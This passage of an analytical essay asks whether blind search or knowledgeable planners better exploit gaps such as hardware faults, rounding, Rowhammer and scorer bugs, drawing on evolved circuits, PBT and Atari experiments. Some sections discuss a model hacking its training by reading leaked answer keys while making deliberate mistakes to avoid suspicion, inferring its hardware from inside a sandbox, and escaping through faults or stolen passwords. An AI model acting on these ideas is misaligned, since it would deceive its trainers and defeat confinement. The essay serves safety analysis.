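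When the experimenters moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, unwanted cooperation fell close to its level without PBT. A learner that cooperated then passed the benefit to the next learner in that copy, a competitor. Cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and an interval of one step.

The same remedy failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of readers change faster. Recommenders with PBT caused less change than equally accurate ones without it until accuracy passed 60%, and more after that.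 The simulation was built so that recommendations would change readers, and the results held only when the mix of readers could change faster than their interests.

None of these learners was a planner, and all were tiny by today's standards. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number when they trained with PBT. The 2020 results therefore can't show how often selection exploits gaps in current language models, for which there is separate evidence. They do show that an outer loop can defeat a restriction on the learner inside it. The extension to planners is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because PBT copies the weights of high-scoring learners without checking whether those weights implement a reflex or a plan. (A planner can also go wrong without any outer loop if its own evaluator is faulty, but that is a different problem.)

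Outer selection can copy an exploit only after some learner has produced it. The learners in these tests had to move one prediction past a threshold or change one probability, which random variation can easily do. If a hardware fault requires a long and exact sequence of operations, some planner has to produce the whole sequence by accident first, and the probabilities of the steps multiply as they did for the program whose goal is zeros. PBT can also copy its learners every few steps, while a company releases only a few models a year and changes many other things between releases, so a small advantage from one quirk could easily get lost. The argument is therefore strongest for large populations of similar systems that compete on an automatic score.

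Behavior that selection builds into a planner this way is also inflexible. If engineers replaced the faulty memory chips, the planners would keep making the same useless memory accesses until selection or further training removed that behavior.

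## The case that detailed knowledge makes planners the stronger exploiters

Once a planner that understood the memory fault learned that engineers had replaced the chips, it would predict no benefit from the old memory accesses, drop them and look for another fault. The third view starts from this flexibility and holds that only ignorance keeps a planner from exploiting a gap. If the planner had an accurate account of its processor, operating system and training code, its model would include gaps it had previously left out. The planner could then combine them into exploits that blind search would almost never find. This is compatible with the indifference argument, but it means that a planner's indifference protects against exploitation only while the planner is ignorant of the gaps.

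### Steps that pay nothing on their own

A chess program may give up a piece because it calculates that doing so leads to a win ten moves later. Blind search can't choose a sacrifice for its later payoff, because it keeps only what has already scored well. Suppose an exploit takes four steps, a random try gets each step right once in a hundred times, and the first three steps are worthless without the fourth. A random try gets the whole sequence right with probability (1/100)⁴, so blind search needs about a hundred million trials on average, while a planner whose model correctly describes all four steps needs one.

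Real planners usually have more gaps in their knowledge. Let p be the chance that a random try gets a step right, q the chance that the planner is right about it, and n the number of steps. Blind search needs about 1/pⁿ trials and the planner about 1/qⁿ, so the planner's advantage is a factor of (q/p)ⁿ, which grows exponentially with n. Even if q is only 1/2, the planner needs about 16 attempts at the four-step exploit. This assumes that it tries something new after each failure, but a planner with a firm false belief about one step will repeat the same mistake.

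The planner must also find the sequence, and in the worst case it has to check a hundred million sequences inside its model. But a failure in the model only uses computing time, while a failure on the real machine may crash it or alert its owners. The planner can also use its knowledge to work backwards from the result it wants and rule out most options without examining them.

If every step is rewarded, as most were for the program that requires zeros, blind search needs only about 400 trials and the planner's advantage matters much less. If nobody understands a gap beforehand, as with the coupling in Thompson's circuit, the planner can at best run a blind search. Researchers have studied how much reasoning helps on real software by comparing blind and reasoned bug finding.

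### Ordinary bugs in the training software

*Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, a 2023 blog post, applies a similar idea to training. In gradient hacking, a system steers its own training, for instance to protect a goal that training would otherwise change. This is hard to do through the mathematics of training. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that gradient descent uses only first derivatives. If part of a network were set up so that changing it would cause a large error elsewhere, gradient descent would not take this into account. It would make the change, cause the error and then train the damage away.

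The 2023 post proposes an easier route and illustrates it with a human captive whom alien scientists train to predict alien text. Surgeons adjust the captive's brain after each wrong answer. The captive cannot understand the surgery well enough to steer it. But the instructor may leave the answer card in view, perhaps because the aliens are blind and read by touch. The captive then only has to read the card and occasionally make a deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion.

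A short calculation shows why an answer key would work for a network too. Let y be the network's prediction, t the stored answer and E = ½(y − t)² the error. The derivative that training uses for a weight w is

∂E/∂w = (y − t) ∂y/∂w

If the network copies t, then y − t is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The network can do this without information about ∂y/∂w, the part that depends on its internal mathematics.

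The network does need a bug through which the expected answers leak, a rough understanding of how training works, and the skill to find and use the bug, which the post puts at the level of an ordinary human programmer. It may also have to do all this in a single forward pass (one run from input to output), unless it finds a way to store information between passes.

The post linked to nanoGPT, a small teaching program for training language models, and asked readers how sure they were that it had no bugs. One commenter thought the program looked fairly safe from bugs that would let simple arithmetic reach memory outside the process, but saw more danger in software that logs, displays or otherwise handles a model's outputs or weights. The post's author had such software in mind, since large training runs pass outputs through complicated logging and analysis, and added that an agent trained in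 a video game might break out through a bug in the game.

Another commenter asked why a system that had taken over the computer would bother with gradients when it could write fake logs. The author agreed that this would be overkill, but replied that reading an answer key may take much less skill than controlling a computer undetected. A further objection was that some tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, have no known answer to steal. The author answered that the trainer must know the answer to compute an error. This is true of text prediction, but reinforcement learning needs only a score, so a system trained that way would look for a bug in the scorer.

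One commenter recalled that automatic program repair had run into this problem by 2013, when a program could avoid failing its tests by removing them. That exploit takes one step and is rewarded immediately, so blind search can find it as well as a planner can. The post's claim matters more for bugs that take several steps to exploit, and incidents with deployed agents now provide better evidence about those than a thought experiment.

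### How a planner could learn what it runs on

To exploit its own hardware, a planner needs to know how such hardware behaves and that it is running on it. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a hypothetical system with the first kind of knowledge but not the second. A language model can get the first kind from its training text, since manuals, security research and the source code of common training software are all on the web. An agent that can run programs may get the second by querying the operating system for the processor model.

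Developers could withhold the manuals and tools. *Side-channels*, a blog post from December 2022 or earlier, argues that a system inside a computation would then have no other way to get this knowledge. The post distinguishes information that leaves a computation from information that enters it. Someone outside can spy on a computer through any physical effect, including sound, magnetic fields and timing. A system inside a mathematical function has no microphone or clock, only the function's inputs and what follows from them.

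Suppose the function turns an input x into a result y = f(x), and every machine m computes it correctly. The result is then the same on every machine, so

P(m | x, y) = P(m | x)

and anyone who already knows x learns nothing about the machine from y. At most, according to the post, the system could infer that whatever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and the author is not confident even of that.

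The argument has two practical conditions. First, the training inputs must be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like beings had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, and simulations of randomly shaped objects under Newton's laws nearly do. Second, the sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clocks, network access, randomness or other sources of variation. The author says neither condition holds by default and urges people in AI laboratories to push for both.

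The argument relies heavily on the word "correctly", and a machine with abstraction gaps may compute something else. The argument also limits only what a system can learn, not the physical effects the system has by accident.

### Rounding errors

The first reply to the post was that even deterministic code reveals something about the machine running it. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total depend on how the list was split.

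Adding the four numbers 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic shows this. The true sum is 2. A single core that adds from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding and gets 1. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, rounding removes both 1s and the total is 0. If one core adds the first and third numbers and the other adds the second and fourth, the total is 2. A program with a model of how rounding works can therefore tell these three arrangements apart without a clock or any outside information.

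Each arrangement gives the same answer every time, so the calculation is deterministic. But the result now depends on the machine, so it has the form fₘ(x), and the equation above no longer holds.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used such differences to identify the graphics processors (GPUs) on which models were running. They trained a classifier on the bit patterns of output scores from known processors. With full access to the model, the classifier identified processors with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without that access, the best results were about three times as good as guessing. The classifier could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, a similar processor whose calculations gave the same results.

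A model's outputs therefore contain information about its hardware, but extracting it requires comparing them with outputs from known processors. Zhang and colleagues assumed that they could rent every candidate processor and see what it produced. A system inside the computation would have to know or calculate what each candidate would produce.

The post's author responded to the rounding objection by questioning how much rounding would reveal about our world, since binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic are natural choices that alien computers would probably use too. One commenter replied that every small choice in a number format, such as how many digits to store, adds a few bits of information, and that nobody knows how many bits an AI would need.

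This exchange is about a system that doesn't know which universe it is in. A model trained on web text knows what computers people build. If it considers 64 types of machine equally likely, it needs only log₂ 64 = 6 bits to identify its own. The author concedes the underlying point and says that nobody took this kind of care in assembling CommonCrawl, MassiveText and YouTube-8M, which are large collections of web text and video. The author is confident only about narrow systems that a careful laboratory trains on restricted data, not about language models trained on web data.

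### Timing and nondeterminism

The commenter v redex objected that modern processors leak information in both directions, citing Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a confined program, such as a script on a web page, read data it has no permission to see. The author replied that the program must measure time to do this, so the attack would be impossible without a clock or anything that behaves like one. A further reply suggested that memory faults might serve as a crude clock, because whether a bit flips depends on how fast a program accesses the memory. The commenter argued only that nobody could be confident of having removed every possible clock, and didn't claim that this one would work.

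Errors from cosmic rays are less worrying. The author cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. That gives an expected 0.0002 to 0.06 faults over the run. For a run a hundred times as long, the expected number would be 0.02 to 6, and these would be random bits with no useful information about life on Earth. Rowhammer is different because the program's own memory accesses cause the errors, and *GPUThor* found error correction insufficient against it on graphics processors.

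The author also claimed that laboratories could make training deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed. Engineering work supports this for repeated runs on the same kind of hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. The system's matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the standard method in most major cases.

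Getting the same bits on different hardware takes more computing time. Fixing the order of additions isn't enough, because processors from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for a 4-bit number format by making the sums exact. Its method gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors over 200 training steps of a model with eight billion parameters. It made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower with larger inputs and up to 77.3% slower with smaller ones. The argument in *Side-channels* requires identical results across hardware, because a result that is merely repeatable can still reveal which machine produced it.

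Companies that serve models to the public often provide neither property. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes an explanation of why the same question can get different answers even when the settings rule out random choice. The main reason is that servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding, so other people's use of the service slightly affects a computation that formally receives only one user's text.

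The effect is sometimes large enough to matter. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model in which changing the batch size and the number and type of processors shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. To learn from such variation, a system would have to repeat a calculation and compare the results. An agent that can run code and save files can do that easily, but a text predictor that gets one pass per word can't.

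### Experiments on an incomplete model

A planner may also assign some probability to its model being incomplete and test for what is missing. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to an unusual sequence of operations opening a gap worth 1,000 points. Relying on the gap when it isn't there would lose 50 points, so acting without testing has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 50 = −39.5. A test that reveals whether the gap exists uses up 5 points. If the planner tests first and uses the gap only if it is there, the expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5, which is better than either acting without testing or doing nothing.

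The planner in this example does not know that the gap exists, but it represents the possibility, so it assigns different values to testing and not testing. A planner that is certain its memory never fails gives the possibility a probability of 0 and will not give up anything to run the test. Halpern and colleagues describe a tribe in this position, which performs a ritual before every dawn. The tribe could discover its mistake by skipping the ritual once, but it believes that doing so would be catastrophic.

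Well-chosen experiments can also be far more efficient than random variation. If each one rules out half of the remaining explanations, 20 experiments are enough to identify one explanation among a million. Real experiments are rarely that clean, and the planner must already suspect roughly the right thing to design them.

People already learn about closed hardware and software this way. *Hawkeye* (2026) used numerical experiments to work out how the matrix units of some NVIDIA processors multiply, align and add numbers. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix calculations, well enough to match its results bit for bit on three types of processor. They also found a logic bug in the library that they had not been looking for. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study that introduced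 Rowhammer in 2014 tested 129 memory modules and found the fault in 110.

These researchers had advantages that a confined system may lack, such as a choice of machines and plenty of time. But much of what they learned came from choosing inputs and examining outputs, which an agent that can run code on the processor could also do.

### Easier ways in

Some security researchers think people discuss hardware attacks far more often than attackers use them. In September 2025, Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland wrote to a security mailing list that no real attacker had ever used Rowhammer or ever would, because there were "about, oh, six million much easier ways" (quoted in Obenour (2025), in *CVE-2023-51767*). Demi Marie Obenour asked on the same list whether hardware might become the weakest link in well-protected systems. Gutmann (2025), in *CVE-2023-51767*, answered that attackers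 use what they know works, such as buying stolen passwords.

Heckel and colleagues likewise know of no Rowhammer attack outside academia. They examined 32 papers on such attacks and found recurring weaknesses, including small samples, unrealistic scenarios and exaggerated assumptions about what an attacker can do. By contrast, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, calls Rowhammer and Spectre a serious concern because attackers can exploit them in practice and machines already in use are hard to fix.

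The sceptics' point counts against stories in which an AI escapes through its memory chips, but it gives little reason to worry less about planners. A planner that knows many gaps can compare how hard they are to exploit, and if Gutmann is right, it will choose a stolen password or a badly configured server over a hardware fault. *Gradient hacking via actual hacking* similarly prefers a software bug to difficult mathematics.

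Obenour's question is still unanswered for systems whose owners have blocked the easy attacks. Most recorded attacks also came from outsiders, who had to get their code onto a machine before they could disturb its memory. An AI agent with permission to run programs doesn't need that first step.

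## Whether the search is scored by the real machine or by a formal description of it

All three views assume that blind search can exploit gaps nobody has described. But blind search keeps whatever scores well, so what it can exploit depends on how candidates are scored. A score from a real machine includes everything the machine's physics contributes, while a score from a simulation includes only what the programmers put in, plus any faults in the simulation. It is therefore disputed whether blind search reaches every gap or only those that can affect a candidate's score. Experiments on circuits and neural networks support the second answer, and also help test Byrnes's claim that backpropagation, unlike trial and error, cannot strengthen a Rowhammer exploit.

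### Circuits scored on a real chip

Thompson scored every candidate for his tone discriminator on the chip itself. He gave the circuits no clock and no off-chip components, so they had no obvious way to time their input. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output, with small oscillations too fast for the chip's logic to follow. The best circuit at generation 2,550 produced waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

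The result depended closely on how he scored the circuits. In his earlier experiments, which failed, he had used the logic threshold, which is part of the digital description of the chip. Scoring by that threshold discards the voltage differences that the description ignores, even though the circuit being scored is real.

The final score also included the correction that stopped bare wires from scoring. With i for the integrator's reading after each tone, it was

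F = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The constants differ by about 0.7%, which is how far apart the two readings were for a bare wire. The integrator lay between the circuits and their scores, so until Thompson corrected for this difference, selection exploited a quirk of the measuring device instead of anything in the chip.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson first removed every part with no wired path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. A program then picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at constant values and undid the change whenever the score fell. This left a working circuit of only 32 cells. Most of the unwired cells the circuit relies on caused only stray pulses or a short delay when fixed, but fixing one of them severely degraded the behaviour, even though its output is not connected to anything.

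The chip's temperature had varied over a ten-degree range centred on 31.2°C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. The output stayed at 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both test tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and at each extreme the output pulsed to the wrong voltage on one of the tones.

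He also loaded the final population onto a different square of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit again. When he moved this population back to the original square, the best circuit again did worse and a different one worked perfectly.

Selection had thus fitted the circuit to one chip at roughly one temperature, because candidates were scored under those conditions. Thompson proposed to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly on the others, so the feedback would discourage that kind of exploit even though the search would still be blind.

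The manufacturer later discontinued this type of chip, which halted such work for nearly two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a modern chip. They evolved an oscillator, scoring each circuit by how often its output rose through 2 volts in one second. This score did not measure how regular the pulses were, and the best circuit reached the target count with irregular dips in a high voltage. Its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz from one measurement to the next.

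When Whitley and colleagues loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third oscillated at a quite different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the circuit behaved normally again once the chip cooled. Their work supports Thompson's finding that a circuit can depend on the particular chip it runs on, but it does not replicate his tone discriminator, which they were still trying to recreate at the time.

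### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search that found a signal from outside the circuit. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect components in any combination by opening and closing switches. He supplied ten transistors and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score for oscillation alone could not guide the early search. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise.

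Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak and fluctuated rapidly, and they seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each score came from twenty samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and over those two milliseconds the radio signal was steady enough to be scored as an oscillation. The metal tracks on the board, connected to an open switch, served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand nearby.

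The radio depended on two gaps. An amplified signal scored as progress towards an oscillator, and the circuit diagram left out the radio waves in the room. If Layzell had measured for longer or shielded the board, selection might not have favoured the receiver.

Other circuits depended on equally odd things. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that they relied on electric charge left by the original order.

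From these cases they conclude that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit's behaviour. But selection could respond to parts of the environment such as cosmic rays or the colour of the laboratory walls only if they changed the output voltage during the samples.

### The same search in a simulation

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio. A programmer must decide in advance which influences reach a component and what they do to it, so a simulated circuit cannot pick up radio waves unless someone has simulated them too. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the evolved oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected the real circuit to have, it failed to oscillate. However, a circuit that relied on the oscilloscope did work in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistance.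 With that influence in the description, a search scored by the simulation could have exploited it too.

A genetic algorithm scored in simulation has much the same restriction as a planner whose model leaves out a gap, even though the algorithm doesn't understand circuits. If the simulator doesn't model radio reception, two circuits that differ only in how well they receive radio waves get the same score. According to Whitley and colleagues, simulation now dominates the field because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a chip.

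A search scored in simulation can still exploit the program that computes the score. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolution strategy to train neural networks of about 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. In each round they tried 798 random variations of the current network and moved it towards a weighted average of the best, usually the top fifty. They scored each variation by the points it earned in the running game.

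In the game Qbert the method found two bugs. In the first, which players already knew about, the character lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, earns the points for killing the enemy without losing a life, and can repeat this forever. In the second, which was new, the game fails to advance after a certain sequence of moves completes the first level, and the platforms blink while the points pile up. People have since reproduced the second bug on the original Atari console, so it is not limited to the software in which the network trained.

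No one had described that bug, but it was part of the program that counted the points. An ordinary circuit simulator, by contrast, would not have included the radio waves. Whether the scoring process contains a gap therefore matters more than what people know about it. A simulator also runs on a physical computer, so a hardware fault could in principle alter a simulated score. The difference between a real machine and a formal description is clearest for methods that never run what they evaluate. Backpropagation comes close to this in how it computes derivatives.

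### Arithmetic near zero

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then normally applies a simple nonlinear function. Without that function, the network is mathematically linear and extra layers add nothing, because two multiplications in a row are equivalent to one: W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x. *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (Jakob Foerster, OpenAI, 2017) shows that such a network is not exactly linear on a real computer, and that evolution strategies can exploit this.

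The usual 32-bit format stores a number with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Its smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The gap between 0 and that number is 2²³ (about eight million) times as wide as the gap between that number and the next one up. (OpenAI gives the factor as 2²⁰, which doesn't fit a 23-bit fraction.) When a result falls between 0 and the smallest number, the machine replaces it with 0, which programmers call underflow. Some hardware fills this gap with extra numbers, but TensorFlow, the software library in this experiment, switched them off for everything except matrix multiplication.

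The machine's addition is not linear near zero. For example, the true sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. If the machine starts with the first two numbers, it gets 0.9m, rounds it to 0, and then adds m to get m. If it starts with the last two, it gets −0.6m, rounds that to 0, and ends up with 2.5m.

Ordinary networks work with much larger numbers and hardly ever meet this effect, so OpenAI brought it about deliberately. The program divides the values in the first layer by 2¹²⁵, keeps them at that scale through the second, and multiplies by 2¹²⁵ at the end. An ordinary value v becomes v/2¹²⁵, which equals 2vm. If v lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is smaller than m and the machine turns it into 0. In effect the values pass through the function

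φ(v) = 0 if |v| < 0.5, and φ(v) = v otherwise

which is a nonlinear function of the kind that makes extra layers useful. In the program's formulas, however, the division and multiplication cancel out and φ(v) is simply v.

Foerster trained the network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With backpropagation, a deep linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. With evolution strategies and the scaled values, it reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones.

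Evolution strategies could do this because they work from measured scores. Once the method has the score sᵢ for each random change εᵢ to the weights θ, it computes

θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) Σ sᵢ εᵢ

where N is the number of variations, σ their size and α a step size. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain, this requires only the value of the score for each variation and never its derivative. If underflow improves a score, the improvement is in sᵢ and the weights move towards it.

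Sarkar, Foerster and colleagues have since scaled the method to more than a million variations at a time. They trained a language model that computes entirely in 8-bit integers, and it predicted text slightly better than a standard model trained with backpropagation (3.40 against 3.58 bits per byte, where lower is better). The result shows that evolution strategies are no longer limited to tiny networks, but it is weak evidence about which method exploits arithmetic better, because the two models had different designs and number formats.

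The 2017 experiment is good evidence that a search scored by a running machine can refine its use of behavior that the formulas leave out, but much weaker evidence that it can discover such behavior. The experimenter knew about underflow and scaled the network so that it would happen constantly, which meant the search did not have to find the effect. The search still had to arrange some 670,000 weights and other parameters to make the effect useful.

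### Byrnes's claim about backpropagation

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes recommends backpropagation partly because it offers some protection against Rowhammer. If a network's memory accesses happen to corrupt its error signal in its favour, he expects backpropagation to be as likely to drop that access pattern as to keep it. Trial and error or numerical differentiation would keep the pattern and improve it.

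A commenter objected that if the exploit lowers the error, the gradient must push towards it. Byrnes replied by distinguishing the nominal error f(θ), which the program's formulas define, from the actual error F(θ), which the computer ends up with. Both are functions of the weights θ, and they are almost always equal, but they differ where running the network corrupts the hardware. Backpropagation computes ∇f, the gradient of the nominal error, so following it won't necessarily lead towards the minimum of F. The commenter accepted this.

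The linear-network results fit the claim. Evolution strategies measured F, backpropagation differentiated f, and only the first did much better than a linear network should. But backpropagation is less formal than Byrnes's account suggests, because it takes its numbers from a real run of the network. Consider a network with one hidden value h = φ(wx), output y = uh and error ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer. Backpropagation computes

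∂E/∂u = (y − t) h and ∂E/∂w = (y − t) u x

Here y and h are the values the machine actually produced, including any underflow, so the derivative for u is correct for the real machine. Only the derivative for w is wrong, because it uses a slope of 1 for φ everywhere, while the real slope is 0 for values that underflow.

Backpropagation can learn to use effects that a gap already has on the values inside a network. It cannot calculate how earlier weights should change to produce those effects, though the wrong slope it calculates may happen to point the right way. For example, suppose x = 1, u = 1, t = 1 and w = 0.4. The hidden value underflows, so the output is 0. Backpropagation raises w to correct this, and when w passes 0.5 the output jumps from 0 to 0.5.

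A network with scaled values might therefore do better than 94% in training even with backpropagation. OpenAI gives one result for backpropagation and does not say whether that network's values were scaled the same way. If they weren't, the two networks differed in both training method and scale, and the method may account for only part of the improvement.

Rowhammer is a harder case for backpropagation than underflow. No formula in the program connects memory accesses with a flipped bit, so the formal slope doesn't indicate which weights would cause one. The effect of a flip depends on where the bit is.

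Byrnes imagines the flip in the stored value of the error. Backpropagation starts from y − t, not from that stored value, so the flip has no effect on the weights unless developers use the stored errors to choose between training runs, which brings back outer selection. His claim is least likely to be wrong in this case.

If the flip makes the output and the stored answer agree, by changing either one, that example stops changing the weights, just as when a network copies a leaked answer. Other examples still change the weights without regard to the exploit and may destroy it by accident. If the flip occurred on every example, though, training would stop with the exploit in place. Byrnes grants that Rowhammer could disturb the gradient calculation but doubts that training would lock the disturbance in and search for better versions. Training could lock it in if every example were affected,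 but nothing would lead the network to that case, and flips are extremely unlikely to produce agreement on every example by accident.

Byrnes's claim about numerical differentiation also needs qualifying, because that method does measure F, but only with tiny changes to the weights. In the example above, changing w from 0.4 to 0.40001 leaves the output at 0, so the measured slope is 0 and doesn't reveal the jump at 0.5. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 would carry w past 0.5 about 16% of the time. Numerical differentiation detects a jump only when the weights are already very close to it, while evolution strategies with larger changes can find one farther away. Sarkar and colleagues prove a related result, that evolution strategies with small enough changes approach the ordinary derivative, even for many scores that contain jumps.

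The size of the changes and the source of the score matter more than whether a method mutates or follows a slope. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analyses a genetic algorithm that makes several mutants of one parent and keeps the best. When the mutations are small, the algorithm behaves on average like gradient descent with limited steps and added noise. It follows the slope of F if the real machine scores the mutants, and the slope of f if a description does.

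### Where policy gradients fall

Much reinforcement learning uses backpropagation and real rewards together. In a policy-gradient method, a network with weights θ gives a probability π(a) to each possible action a. The program picks an action at random according to these probabilities, receives a reward R and changes the weights in the direction

R ∇ log π(a)

The second factor shows how to make the action more likely, and backpropagation computes it from the network's formulas. The first factor is a number from the environment, and using it doesn't require a formula for how the environment produced it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that the version of evolution strategies OpenAI used for Atari games has the same mathematical form as REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, but evolution strategies make random changes to the weights, while REINFORCE makes random choices among actions.

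Suppose a faulty sensor gives a robot a reward of 1 for one action, and every other action earns 0. The robot takes that action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ), where θ is a single weight and p starts at 1%. The average change in θ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is always positive. With a step size of 1, the robot takes the rewarded action half the time after roughly 110 updates. Backpropagation doesn't prevent this, because the fault is in the reward R.

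Some protection remains for faults that the network's own arithmetic triggers. Let R(a, θ) be a reward that depends both on the action and directly on the weights. The average reward is J = Σ π(a) R(a, θ), and its full derivative has two parts:

∇J = Σ R ∇π + Σ π ∇R

Policy gradients estimate only the first sum. Usually this is the whole derivative, because the weights affect the reward only through the action. But if the network's calculations flip a bit that raises the reward by the same amount whatever the action, the benefit appears in the second sum. It adds nothing to the first because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. Evolution strategies vary the weights and measure the resulting reward, so they respond to both sums.

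Byrnes's reassurance about backpropagation therefore applies to reinforcement learning only when the network's own computation triggers the fault. An agent that writes and runs programs can also trigger a memory fault by running code that accesses memory in the right pattern. If the fault raises the reward, policy-gradient training strengthens that behaviour as it would any other rewarded action.

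### Real outputs with formal slopes

Engineers who train light-based and analogue computers have run comparisons close to the one needed for this dispute. These devices never match their digital models exactly. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes training in simulation, training the device itself, and hybrid schemes where the device computes but some of the optimization happens outside it.

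*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) introduced physics-aware training, which sends the input through the real device, measures the output and compares it with the correct answer. The program then adjusts the controls using derivatives from a digital model of the device. The team used this method to train a system that recognises spoken vowels by passing laser pulses through a crystal five times in sequence, with about 250 adjustable settings.

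Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy, while training wholly in simulation and then transferring the settings to the device never got above about 40%. Wright and colleagues had fitted the digital model to measurements and call it remarkably accurate, but its small errors accumulated from one simulated layer to the next. Physics-aware training used the device's real outputs at every layer, so the error it worked from was always the true one, though its gradients were only approximate.

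Physics-aware training corrects for the gaps it encounters, but it doesn't search for them as the Sussex experiments did. Suppose the model predicts that a device outputs w, while the real device outputs w + 0.3, and the target is 1. Training in simulation sets w to 1, and the real output is 1.3. Physics-aware training measures the 1.3, uses the model's slope of 1 to lower w, and settles at w = 0.7, where the real output is correct even though the model omits the 0.3 offset. But suppose the device also does something very useful when w is above 5. Nothing in the model leads training toward that region, so the method won't explore it.

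The correction also depends on slopes that point roughly the right way. According to *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026), small discrepancies between a device and its digital model can cause slope errors that build up over many layers and make training unstable. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) describes measuring the slopes, or the responses to small changes, on the device itself instead. A physical effect missing from the model can then influence the direction of training as well as the error.

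Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, applied physics-aware training to a chip that steers a laser beam using projected patterns of light to control about 10,000 small regions. They first spent around 43 hours collecting 500,000 measurements, then fitted a digital model to them. The model includes distortions in the chip whose cause they could not identify. A model can therefore represent a gap that nobody understands, if the gap affects the data used to fit the model. Training the chip for each task then took 100 rounds, or 10 to 20 minutes. In the best case, where the task was to send four beams to four chosen outputs, at most about 0.2% of the light leaked into a wrong output.

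### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments compares all the methods on the same machine with the same gap. A decisive test would start every method from the same network, one that triggers a known fault about 1% of the time, and record whether that rate rises. The experimenters would train separate groups of copies with backpropagation, numerical differentiation, evolution strategies and policy gradients. They would then repair the fault and measure how much performance fell, to confirm that the networks had come to rely on it.

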